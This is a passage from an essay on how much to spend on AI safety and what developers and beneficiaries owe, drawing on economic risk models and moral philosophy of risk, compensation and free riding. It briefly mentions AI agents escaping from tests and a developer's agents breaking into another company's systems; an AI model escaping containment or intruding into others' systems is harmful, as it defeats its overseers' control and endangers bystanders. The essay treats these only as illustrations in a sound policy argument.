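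The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on several assumptions as well as on who pays. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Someone who thinks safety research achieves less would expect a smaller fall. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it continues afterwards, a constant split under the same 5 per cent limit leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

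The regulator in this model controls a single developer and can hold its capability research at 50 per cent. By contrast, developers in Gan's race model who had to do more safety research sped up in response, which cancelled part of the benefit. The October paper also measures customers' losses on an index rather than in dollars, so it cannot provide the missing price of a percentage point of safety.

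### Deciding without a known probability

Researchers' estimates of the risk are guesses about something that has never happened. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that answers to the best-known survey may depend on how the questions were framed and on the respondents' overconfidence. He also quotes critics who think the questions assume the danger is real. This uncertainty is not necessarily a reason to spend less. Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds, in which case they might prepare for the worst plausible probability and spend more than an average estimate would justify.

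A funder can avoid part of the problem by working backwards from the cost. At 10 million dollars a life, 340 million American lives are worth 3,400 trillion dollars, so a programme that costs 1 billion dollars is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 3.4 million. The funder then needs to judge only how much the programme lowers the risk, although the reduction can't be larger than the total risk. A reduction of one in 3.4 million is impossible to measure, and almost any project's supporters could claim it. The funder should therefore ask how the project would prevent a disaster, step by step, and judge how likely each step is.

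Some projects may even increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) pointed out that many people who work on AI safety accuse others in the field of making things worse. The commenter, who had not read Jones's paper, feared that a sudden 100 billion dollars a year in funding could do net harm.

### How much money the field could use

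If a researcher costs $500,000 a year with support and equipment (an invented figure), $1.7 billion pays for 3,400 researchers for a year and $100 billion pays for 200,000. Universities and companies could not train 200,000 researchers in a few years, so much of the larger sum would go to higher pay and weaker projects. A budget that grows as new researchers qualify would waste less, and AI agents could do some of the work.

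In Jones's model, returns depend only on the total spent and not on how fast the budget grows. Suppose a programme can use 2 billion dollars well this year and 30 per cent more each year after that. It could use about 7 billion in its sixth year and 28 billion in its eleventh. A government that accepts Jones's simple case should still not start with 170 billion, but it has good reason to pay for training and equipment now.

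More funding may also fail to reduce part of the risk. Joshua Gans, another economist, argues that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. He thinks this will not happen because AI is too valuable. His claim that there is no other known way is too strong if the research on controlling untrustworthy systems works. But Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so their cost includes AI's lost benefits as well as the safety budget.

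### The cost of delay

Some of those benefits could save lives. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to treatments that prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each month of delay would then mean 500,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a month's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000. That is about 0.6 per cent of the total risk for someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of it for the sceptic.

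The example counts every death equally. Patients who would gain from new treatments are often old, so counting years of life instead would make delay look better. A country could also speed up the medical uses of AI while it slowed the most dangerous systems, which would further reduce the harm from delay.

In an earlier paper from 2024, Jones asked how great a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If each percentage rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept a risk of 33 per cent. If a percentage rise adds less as people get richer, the figure drops to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent even in the second case, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

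That result assumes that everyone faces the same trade-off. A patient with months to live may gain from faster AI development, while a healthy child has more years to lose if it goes wrong. Safety research that doesn't delay development avoids this conflict, which is a reason to fund it before or alongside any slowdown.

### People and harms outside the estimate

Jones's figures cover only American lives, but extinction would kill everyone. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life in Europe are about half those in the United States, in line with incomes. The next table applies different values of a statistical life to the sceptic's programme, which removes a tenth of a 0.01 per cent risk over 20 years. The 1 million dollar value in the table is an invented average.

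| Who counts | Worth per year |
|---|---|
| Americans, at $10 million each | $1.7 billion |
| Americans at $10 million, everyone else at $1 million | $5.5 billion |
| Everyone at $10 million | $40 billion |

The values in the middle row are based on what people can pay, so a life in a poor country counts for a tenth of an American one. A government that finds this unacceptable can use a single value for everyone, but its taxpayers would then pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners. Chevalier expects other countries to free-ride on American research. She also warns that if the United States limited its AI development, some of those countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage.

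The estimate also leaves out every harm short of death. A sexual picture of the schoolteacher kills no one, so this method assigns no value to work that prevents it, however much she would pay to avoid it. A funder considering such work has to value it separately.

The baseline also leaves out future people. Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present one, and values each life twice as much because none of it has been lived yet. This triples the value at stake and raises the sceptic's figure from 1.7 billion dollars a year to 5.1 billion. Adding more generations raises it further, but then most of the benefit goes to people who can neither pay for the research nor vote for it, and the case for paying depends on what present people owe them.

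## What developers owe to the people they put at risk

Asking people what they would pay for safety makes sense when they are buying airbags, but less so when a company is creating the danger, because people shouldn't normally have to buy protection from whoever endangers them. The philosopher Robert Nozick observes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone who pays another person not to harm him is no better off than if that person did not exist.

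Safety work can therefore be voluntary for one organisation and a duty for another. If a university works out how to stop AI agents escaping from tests, it helps companies like Hugging Face, but those companies could not have complained if it had studied something else. If OpenAI stops its own agents from breaking into Hugging Face, it has only avoided exposing that company to harm.

*Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri, 2019) describes activities that people may engage in only if they observe certain duties of care. For example, people may drive only if they are sober and their brakes work. If releasing a powerful AI system is a similar activity, then testing and containing the system are conditions for releasing it permissibly, and the developer can't count them as contributions to a public good.

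This duty applies more directly to safety practice than to safety research. A developer that does not know how to contain a system can meet the duty by not building it. It has to do the research, or pay someone else to, only if it wants to go ahead. If it then publishes the results and makes its rivals' systems safer too, it does more for bystanders than the duty requires.

### Why a right against risk is hard to define

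If people had a right against any risk, nobody would be allowed to drive, because every car might hit someone. If they had a right only against actual harm, a developer that released dangerous agents but happened to harm nobody would have done nothing wrong. A right only against acts certain to cause harm would protect almost nobody. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes Barbara Fried's remark that even someone who points a gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt him, because the gun could misfire.

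Some risks must therefore be permissible and others not, but philosophers have struggled to say which. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder finds few attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights, and considers those attempts no more than sketches.

An invented case helps to compare the main answers. A developer is about to release a system that will give each of a billion bystanders a one-in-a-million chance of dying, perhaps because it disrupts hospitals. The system also has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a new medicine, which would save one in 25,000 of the people who can get it. Of the billion bystanders, 300 million live in places where nobody will supply the medicine.

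| | Can get the medicine | Cannot get it |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | 700 million | 300 million |
| Each person's added chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Each person's chance of being saved | 4 in a million | None |
| Expected deaths | 700 | 300 |
| Expected lives saved | 2,800 | None |

A driver who exposed one pedestrian to a one-in-a-million risk of death would probably have taken enough care. But if a developer imposes a billion such risks and they are independent, it is practically certain to kill somebody, and the number of deaths will be close to 1,000. Helmreich and Pritchard argue that a test based on probability fails for agents that operate on this scale, and that we need another way to judge whether they take due care.

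The risks might not be independent. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the system kills all billion people at once. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000, but almost certainly nobody will die. Ordinary accidents look more like independent risks, while an AI catastrophe looks more like this single shared risk.

### Adding up the costs and benefits

On the cost-benefit view, the release is better than no release, because it is expected to save 2,800 lives and cause 1,000 deaths. But the developer must also compare it with safer ways of releasing the system. An extra precaution that halved the danger would be expected to save 500 lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, the developer should take the precaution if it costs less than $5 billion. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can therefore demand a great deal of safety work without appealing to rights.

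The usual objection is that the method ignores who bears the risk. *Risk Ethics* says that utilitarians who maximise expected benefit see no moral difference between endangering oneself for some advantage and endangering someone else for it. In the example, 300 million people face a danger only so that others can have a medicine, and moving all the danger onto them would not change the totals.

The calculation also assumes that the figure of one in a million is correct. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose the developer is 99 per cent confident in its figure, but the true risk is one in 10,000 if its analysis is wrong. The expected number of deaths is then about 2,000, half of them due to the possible mistake. Having outsiders check the analysis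 could therefore be worth as much as a large improvement in the system.

### Forbid the risk or pay for it

Nozick asks whether society should forbid acts that may violate other people's rights, or permit them if the person responsible pays compensation. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. A society could ban a risky act and punish it even if nobody is hurt. It could instead allow the act and require the person to compensate those who are hurt, or everyone he exposes to the risk.

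Nozick gives several reasons why compensation afterwards is not always enough. Someone who is told that a stranger may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 will spend the month in fear, even if that would fully cover the injury. People who are never attacked would feel that fear too, and nobody would pay them for it. Nozick also objects that full compensation gives the whole gain to the person who imposes the risk.

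On the other hand, banning every risk that people have not agreed to would rule out many useful activities, because it is often impossible or too expensive to ask everyone first, as it would be for a developer who had to negotiate with a billion people.

The developer can't compensate the people it kills. For such cases, Nozick suggests that the next best policy might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk. At 10 million dollars a life, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth 10 dollars. If the people who have a chance of getting the medicine count as paid by that chance, the developer owes 10 dollars to each of the other 300 million people, or 3 billion dollars. Finding and paying them all could easily cost billions more. Nozick accepts that such costs may make the fairest arrangement impractical.

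Ten dollars is also the least these people should accept. If the developer expects to earn 30 billion dollars from the release, it would keep 27 billion after paying them, while they would only break even. In a real negotiation they could have asked for more. Nozick thinks the best way to find out how much more is to let the two sides negotiate, which is impossible here.

Nozick admits that he has no principled way to say how small a risk must be before it stops violating rights. One could set the limit at the expected harm of the smallest violation, but the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit would be a penny. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of death reaches that limit, and the developer's risk would be a thousand times too high.

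In the version where everyone may die at once, no developer could pay for the loss. Nozick asks whether society may forbid a risky act because the person doing it could not pay for the harm it might cause. He is uneasy about such bans because the person may never hurt anyone, like an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. He concludes that people who ban the epileptic from driving for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.

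But Nozick does not extend this to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process and has other profitable options. The neighbours may stop him without paying for his lost profits. A developer resembles the manufacturer much more than the driver, because training the most capable AI models is not a normal part of life and a company that has to wait can sell its existing models. If the comparison holds, governments may delay a dangerous system without compensating its developer.

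### Justifying the risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another way to protect the 300 million. It holds that an act is right only if we can justify it to every person it affects. Contractualists compare the strongest individual objection on each side and do not add objections together. In Rüger's example, we should save Ann, who is terminally ill, rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

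Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after it has led to harm. Rüger explains the dispute with a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If we judge by the outcome, we should choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die with the second, and a child who dies has a far stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg.

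Frick judges the choice by each child's prospects before the outcome is known, and chooses the riskier vaccine because it is in every child's interest. If full health is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. But Frick would reject a vaccine that saved 999,000 children and was certain to fail for 1,000 whom we could name, because it is not in the interest of those 1,000.

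If we judge the developer by the outcome, it should not release the system, because about 1,000 people will almost certainly die and there is a 90 per cent chance that the medicine will save nobody. But almost any large public project will also lead to somebody's death. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. Contractualists who look at outcomes struggle to justify the risks of most public policy, while those who look only at prospects may end up with something close to cost-benefit analysis.

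Judging beforehand can protect bystanders less than cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose there is no medicine, and the system's only benefit is a gain of 50 dollars for each of ten users. Each bystander bears a risk worth 10 dollars. If we compare one person with one person, the user has the stronger claim, so the developer may cause 1,000 expected deaths for a total gain of 500 dollars. A contractualist can avoid this by giving exposure to harm at least five times as much weight as a missed benefit. But then the distinction between harming and not helping protects bystanders, not the decision to judge beforehand.

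Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* shows why that distinction matters. AMF is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. On the contractualist approach the paper describes, the strength of a person's claim to help depends largely on how much the help improves that person's prospects. Preventing a small risk to everyone therefore matters much less than protecting a child in serious danger from malaria. That may be a good reason for a donor to buy bed nets instead of funding AI safety, but it doesn't excuse a developer, who, unlike the donor, created the risk.

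Rüger's own objection is that Frick's view makes too much depend on what we happen to know. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill one of them, Zeta, or leave the other 25 with disfiguring injuries. We should save Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in Zeta's position. Each hostage then has slightly better prospects if the villain kills one person than if he injures 25, so Frick would have to let him kill. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should change the answer.

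This matters for developers because they can often choose how much to find out. Suppose the danger falls mainly on patients in hospitals with old software. If the developer doesn't look into this, it can tell everyone that their risk is one in a million. Frick accepts ignorance only when finding out would be unreasonably expensive. A developer that relies on his argument must therefore investigate who is most exposed, at least where that is cheap.

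*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that contractualists who judge a risk before its outcome is known cannot explain why the victims should receive compensation, because the developer has already justified the gamble to them if it was in their interest. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, offers a possible explanation. A person may reasonably take a risk and still have to make amends if it turns out badly, because the duty to make amends usually extends an earlier responsibility to prevent the harm.

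Some philosophers try to combine the two approaches. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both approaches. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that very many people will suffer serious harm rather than save a few people from the same harm for certain. If he is right, the developer can't dismiss the one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone just because probably nobody will die.

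### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Other considerations can override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This explains why driving is usually acceptable, since a pedestrian faces some danger from cars but can also drive, take a bus or call an ambulance.

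The release of the AI system fails this test because it exposes 300 million people to a risk and gives them nothing in return. The 2,800 lives it is expected to save are all outside that group. The developer could change that by paying to supply the medicine everywhere. Each of the 300 million would then have a four-in-a-million chance of being saved, and the expected number of lives saved would rise by 1,200. Hansson's condition thus gives the developer a specific way to make the release acceptable, whereas cost-benefit analysis supports the release even without the wider supply.

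Whether a developer can justify the risks it imposes depends on how broadly we define the system. If the system includes all technological progress, a developer can say that nearly everyone alive benefits from it and so justify almost any risk. Even a careful developer may fail if we count only a single release, because among a billion people some will always be too old or too ill to benefit. A reasonable test would compare the risks and benefits of AI development for broad groups of people, and include whether the developer could easily do more for the groups that lose.

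### Consent and expected benefit

People consent to a risk only if they know about it and can refuse it without unreasonable sacrifice, so a developer cannot claim that people accept the risks of new technology just by living in a society that uses it. The schoolteacher knows nothing about the tests that developers run, and she would be no safer if she gave up using computers. An elected government could license the release on her behalf, which is much better than assuming that she agrees, but it could not speak for bystanders in other countries.

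Nozick discusses a better argument, which he attributes to Charles Fried. People would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the freedom to do risky things in return. Nozick objects that children who die from such risks never get a comparable benefit. The argument is weaker still for AI, because only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so a farmer, for example, gains nothing from permission to train one.

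Developers can also claim that everyone will be better off on average, even if nobody has agreed to the risk. This is a serious defence where the benefits reach the people at risk, but developers must compare their plan with the best alternative, not just with never having the technology. Suppose another year of testing would halve the danger, but the delay would deprive people of a twentieth of the medicine's benefit. Someone who can get the medicine would lose 0.2 in a million from the delay and gain 0.5 in a million from the lower risk. The developer therefore cannot use the medicine to justify skipping the tests, although patients who need it within the year may disagree.

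### "If we do not, a less careful rival will"

This defence is best understood as a claim that the developer reduces the total danger. Suppose that if the careful developer holds back, a rival will certainly release a similar system that causes 3,000 expected deaths. If the careful developer releases first and takes the rival's whole market, there will be only 1,000 expected deaths. Each bystander is then safer, so it is hard to see how any of them could object to the release.

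The numbers can easily turn out differently. Let *R* be the expected deaths from the developer's own system and *R*′ those from the rival's. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would go ahead, and *d* the share of the rival's danger that the developer's release would prevent. The release makes bystanders safer only if

*dq* > *R* / *R*′

Here *dq* must be more than a third. If the rival is 80 per cent likely to go ahead and the developer's release prevents a quarter of the danger from the rival's system, *dq* is only 0.2. Expected deaths are then 2,800 if the developer releases and 2,400 if it holds back. A release may even make the rival's system more dangerous by prompting the rival to hurry, in which case *d* is negative. In Gan's race model, two developers slowed down when the third showed restraint, so a developer cannot assume that its conduct does not affect its rivals.

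The defence also depends on the developer judging fairly that it is more careful than its rival. If two companies each give this excuse about the other, at least one is wrong. Each has a commercial reason to believe it is the more careful, so outside evaluators should make the comparison.

Even a developer that really is more careful than its rival may impose only as much risk as it needs to displace that rival. If it could spend a week on tests without losing the market, it still has to run them. Since it claims that only its rival prevents it from waiting, it should welcome a common rule that makes both wait. If it argues against every such rule, we have reason to doubt that claim.

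A developer that replaces a more dangerous rival may be right to go ahead, but it should still compensate the people its own system hurts. Nozick mentions, and then sets aside, the question of whether it matters that a victim would soon have been worse off anyway. Suppose it does matter, and two equally reckless developers are each ready to release a system that will injure the same person. Whichever releases first could avoid paying the victim by saying that the other would have caused the injury the next day.

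### Does calling safety a public good spread the blame?

People often treat AI safety as the responsibility of leading developers and powerful states, which gives those few a clear moral reason to act. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if safety becomes a global public good that everyone should help to provide, each of these developers and states can more easily wait for others to act. They compare this to climate change, where critics object to treaties that hold all countries equally responsible for a problem they did not cause equally. According to a book they quote, the poorest tenth of the world's population contributes less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

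The worry is justified as a prediction about politics, but the conclusion does not follow from the economics. Calling safety a public good is a claim about who benefits from it and leaves open who caused the danger. Widespread vaccination, for example, also protects infants too young for the vaccine, and nobody can exclude them from that protection. Yet it still makes sense to ask whether people who refuse vaccination are morally responsible for the deaths of others, as Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid (2016) do in *Victims, vectors and villains*.

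Adams argues that responsibility for outcomes often is, and should be, widely shared, but sharing it need not reduce anyone's part in it. If two guards both fall asleep and a thief gets in, neither is only half to blame. Similarly, a government that failed to inspect a developer may be at fault for an accident without reducing the developer's fault.

Every dollar that taxpayers spend on a precaution saves the developer a dollar. Suppose a developer owes bystanders 50 million dollars' worth of containment and would have paid for it. If a government pays instead, bystanders are no safer and the developer is 50 million dollars richer. If the developer would have refused, the grant does make people safer, but other developers learn to refuse too. Talk of public goods can do real damage here, which a funder can limit by asking whether a project would merely make the applicant's own system acceptable.

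Climate negotiators dealt with a similar problem through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the UN climate convention adopted after developing countries objected that limits on emissions could hold back their growth. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest starting with national and regional rules, which can keep it clear who is responsible for what. They point out that the Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in American nuclear safety before it contributed to international standards. Where a company can adopt a safety measure by itself, they think an international agreement about it could waste time.

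The two ideas are therefore compatible, provided that developers' own duties come first, and they can even support each other. If three developers each owe bystanders secure containment and none knows how to provide it, they can jointly pay for one research project and share the results. Each would be doing what it owes, and publishing the method would also protect people from a fourth developer that had paid nothing. But no developer's duty covers every danger. If a company goes bankrupt after millions of people have downloaded its model, somebody else has to pay for research on making those copies less dangerous.

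## What people who benefit owe towards the cost

The schoolteacher has put nobody at risk, so she has no duty like a developer's. But she is safer because of research that other people paid for, and some moral philosophers hold that benefiting from other people's efforts can itself create a duty to share the burden. If they are right, most people may owe something towards AI safety; otherwise, anyone who asks the public to pay needs a different argument.

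### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955. When people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, he argued, they have a right to similar restraint from everyone who has benefited. John Rawls restated the principle in 1964 with more conditions, which *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) quotes and examines. The scheme must be just, benefit its members and require some sacrifice from each of them, and its benefits must depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Under these conditions, Rawls held, anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do their part, even if they could get away with doing nothing.

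The condition that nearly everyone's contribution must be needed would exclude safety research, because a single government or foundation can pay for a useful project. Simmons thinks the condition is unnecessary. If a town forbids residents to water their lawns in the evening, to keep up the water pressure, a resident who waters his lawn while his neighbours hold back treats them unfairly, even if it would be enough for half the residents to comply.

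Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle with an example from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A man's neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the district with it. They assign each adult, including him, one day a year to play records and tell stories. He sometimes opens his window and enjoys the broadcasts. His turn comes after 138 days, and Nozick thinks he doesn't have to take it. A year of entertainment may be worth less to the man than the day he would have to give up, and he never asked for it. Nozick concludes that nobody can simply give people benefits and then demand payment.

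Safety researchers did not ask the teacher either. If they sent her a bill, she could give Nozick's answer.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Simmons replies that the principle applies only to people who have accepted a benefit, meaning they either tried to get it and succeeded or took it willingly and knowingly. In his example, a neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow and the residents vote to dig a well. One man angrily refuses to take part, but once the well is finished he fetches water from it every night. He never consented to the scheme, but he plainly owes a share of the cost.

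The man could easily have stayed away from the well, but he could not avoid the benefits of police patrols or cleaner air without moving house. Simmons calls benefits of this kind "open". Simmons thinks people accept an open benefit only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides it and consider the benefit worth what they would have to contribute, and he admits that many beneficiaries do not meet this test. The teacher has never heard of the research that protects her, so by Simmons's standard she owes nothing.

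His standard is much harder on developers. Suppose three companies jointly pay for a containment method and a fourth downloads and uses it. The fourth company went out of its way to get the benefit, like the man at the well. It could reply that the others published the method as a gift, which is a good reply if they asked nothing of users. Companies that want later users to contribute should therefore say so when they publish.

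Arneson (2011) objects that people have no chance to accept or decline some important public goods. If people guard the borders of a valley against bandits, for example, everyone who lives there is safer. He also argues that a person who fails to contribute a fair share acts wrongly even if she does not know the relevant facts, although she may not be to blame. If so, the teacher's ignorance might excuse her, but she would still owe her share.

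### Goods that nobody can do without

Klosko (1987) points out in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that Nozick's examples involve goods of little value. He asks us to imagine a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, but one man would rather carry on as usual. The others will protect him whether or not he serves. Klosko has little doubt that this man is obliged to do his part, though something as serious as ill health might override that obligation.

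Klosko sets three conditions for such an obligation. The good must be worth the effort of providing it, and the scheme must divide its burdens and benefits fairly. The good must also be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that everyone in the community needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. Public broadcasts don't meet this last condition because people can do without them.

These conditions identify who has to contribute, but they do not explain why it is wrong to hold back when one missing contribution hurts nobody. To explain this, Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, considers a passenger who rides without a ticket on a bus that relies on people's honesty. The bus would have run anyway, but Cullity argues that the passenger is unfair because she allows herself to travel free while depending on other passengers not to do the same. He makes the same complaint about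 a fisherman who keeps polluting a lake after all the others have agreed to stop, even though the fisherman never asked them for healthier fish.

Cullity still needs to explain why a householder may refuse to pay elves who repair his shoes overnight and leave a bill. He answers by asking which other demands we would have to accept if we accepted this one. Anybody could then fairly charge anybody else for unrequested services that were worth their price, and practically everyone would end up worse off. A rule that all fishermen make a fair sacrifice to save their common livelihood would not have that result.

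This test is awkward for safety researchers because if they may bill everyone they protect, so may people who work on vaccines, asteroids and earthquake warnings. The teacher could then receive hundreds of demands that she had no time to check. It would be much more reasonable for everyone to pay towards protection chosen by a common body, such as an elected government.

Cullity also exempts people from the charge of free riding if they are raising a legitimate moral objection to a scheme. This covers someone who refuses to support a line of safety research because she has good grounds to think it speeds up dangerous AI, but someone who uses that objection as an excuse to keep her money is still free riding.

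### AI safety research under Klosko's conditions

The sceptic's programme, described in the estimates of what safety is worth, would cost 1.7 billion dollars a year, or 5 dollars for each American. At that price it would only just break even.

Klosko requires that the benefits obviously outweigh the burdens, and the obligation ends when the burdens come close to the benefits. Estimates of how much risk the money would remove differ so widely that it is hard to say the benefits obviously outweigh the burdens. A smaller programme would have a better chance of meeting this test. At 100 million dollars a year, each American would pay about 6 dollars over 20 years. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, the programme would break even by lowering each person's chance of death by one in 1.7 million. The money could also go to the most promising projects first.

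Research may fail. Klosko thinks the citizens of Melos had no obligation to join the defence of their city against an Athenian force so strong that resistance would probably have got everyone killed, because "hopeless causes require volunteers." But the Melians were risking their lives, and a chance of success too slim to justify dying may well justify spending 6 dollars.

**Does everyone need it?** Physical security is one of Klosko's examples, so protection from a catastrophe that could kill everyone should count as something everyone needs. Most other safety work does not, since people can live well with chatbots that make mistakes. Work against sexual deepfakes is a harder case, because such a picture could drive a teacher out of her job, but Klosko wants to use only uncontroversial examples.

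However, research provides the protection people need only if developers use the results. People can also reasonably doubt the danger, and Klosko judges whether people need a good by what it is reasonable to believe. In Klosko's example of a threatened territory, everyone has heard the neighbours' declaration, but well-informed people disagree about whether AI could ever kill everyone. This disagreement makes it harder to tell a doubter that she is benefiting and must pay.

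**Are the shares fair?** A handful of companies create much of this danger and profit from it. It would be unfair for the public to pay for work that these companies already owe to the people they endanger, and Klosko holds that people's obligations to a scheme end when it becomes unfair. The public's obligation is therefore strongest for work that remains after the companies have done their part, such as research on downloaded models whose developer has gone bankrupt.

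**Is there a scheme?** In Klosko's examples, enough people already do their part under common rules. AI safety has some foundations, government institutes and company teams, but nobody has set out what each of its billions of beneficiaries should do. Cullity's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a free-rider problem can exist without any free riding. If nobody produces a good, there are no producers to take advantage of. People's reluctance to pay could in theory lead to a catastrophe without anyone having acted wrongly.

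AI safety has not quite reached that point, because some people do pay. But a foundation that voluntarily gives away a billion dollars has not joined an arrangement in which everyone gives, so it can hardly accuse people who give nothing of cheating.

The argument works better for citizens whose government pays for safety research. Klosko argues that once a scheme provides something people cannot do without, it may also require them to help pay for less essential goods, such as roads, as long as the whole package benefits them and is fair. On this view, a state that already protects its citizens could add safety research to its budget, and the teacher could not withhold her 5 dollars just because she doubted that one item. Simmons would disagree, because he doubts that most citizens have accepted their state's benefits.

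If Klosko is right, fair play gives the teacher a reason to pay her taxes but not to send money to a safety charity. It also doesn't oblige a Canadian to support an American programme, even if the programme makes her safer. Simmons insists that an account of political obligation must not require people to do their part in a foreign country's institutions.

### Duties that do not depend on having benefited

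Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it. His example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save her by wading in and getting his clothes muddy. The passer-by has received nothing from the child and isn't part of any cooperative scheme with her. If safety research saves lives at a modest cost to donors, people who can afford it have the same kind of reason to help.

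But donors can also save lives in other ways. If bed nets against malaria save one life for every 5,000 dollars, a billion dollars spent on them would save 200,000 people. To save as many of the 8 billion people alive today, a billion dollars of safety research would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. That is a far larger reduction than the one in 3.4 million that made the same sum worth spending for Americans alone. A government can pay for everything that is worth more than it costs, but a donor with a fixed sum has to choose. The duty to aid can therefore be a good reason to fund safety research, but someone who buys bed nets instead has not failed in that duty.

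Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could also want everyone to follow. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did it, no one would believe such promises, so no one could get a loan this way. The maxim "I will enjoy the safety that others pay for and pay nothing myself" seems to fail for a similar reason. If everyone followed it, there would be no safety work to enjoy.

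Kant's test is difficult to apply because a person's maxim can be described in more than one way. If everyone followed the maxim "I will give to malaria charities and leave AI safety to others", AI safety would get nothing. But if everyone became a nurse, nobody would grow food, and there is nothing wrong with becoming a nurse. The donor's maxim may instead be "I will give where my money is most needed", which everyone could follow, because people would switch to AI safety once the malaria charities had enough. Kant's test is therefore a good objection to someone who never contributes to anything and relies on others to do so, but a poor one to someone who contributes elsewhere.

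Unlike fair play, the test "What if everyone did that?" does not require a working scheme. But Kagan (2011) notes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that it will not satisfy people who judge an act by its own consequences. They may agree that it would be terrible if nobody paid, and still want to know what their own payment would achieve.

### When one contribution seems to make no difference

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known cases. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current in a thousand victims' machines. The victims end up in agony, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. In another case, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. Each pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share. Parfit concluded that effects too small to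 notice can matter morally, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Kagan argues that many such acts do make a difference on average. When a shop orders chickens in batches, most purchases don't affect the order, but occasionally one triggers a new batch. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes a version by Alastair Norcross. Suppose Americans who eat chicken eat 25 a year each, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give it up. A person who gives it up then has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing the breeding of 250,000 chickens a year. On average, she prevents the breeding of 25 chickens a year, as many as she used to eat.

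The same reasoning applies to a safety laboratory that hires another researcher each time it raises another 500,000 dollars. A gift of 100 dollars has a one-in-5,000 chance of completing that sum. It probably changes nothing this year, but on average it pays for 100 dollars' worth of research.

Budolfson objects that people can often tell that they are nowhere near a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each purchase leads Richard to print about one more shirt. But anyone who knows his sales figures can see that the 18,001st sale is extremely unlikely, so one more purchase has practically no effect.

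The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that this kind of argument also applies to groups. Even 1,000 extra customers would leave Richard's sales at 17,000 or fewer, so they would have no more reason to buy shirts together than each has alone. Someone who withholds a contribution that is pointless for this reason is not letting down a group that could have succeeded.

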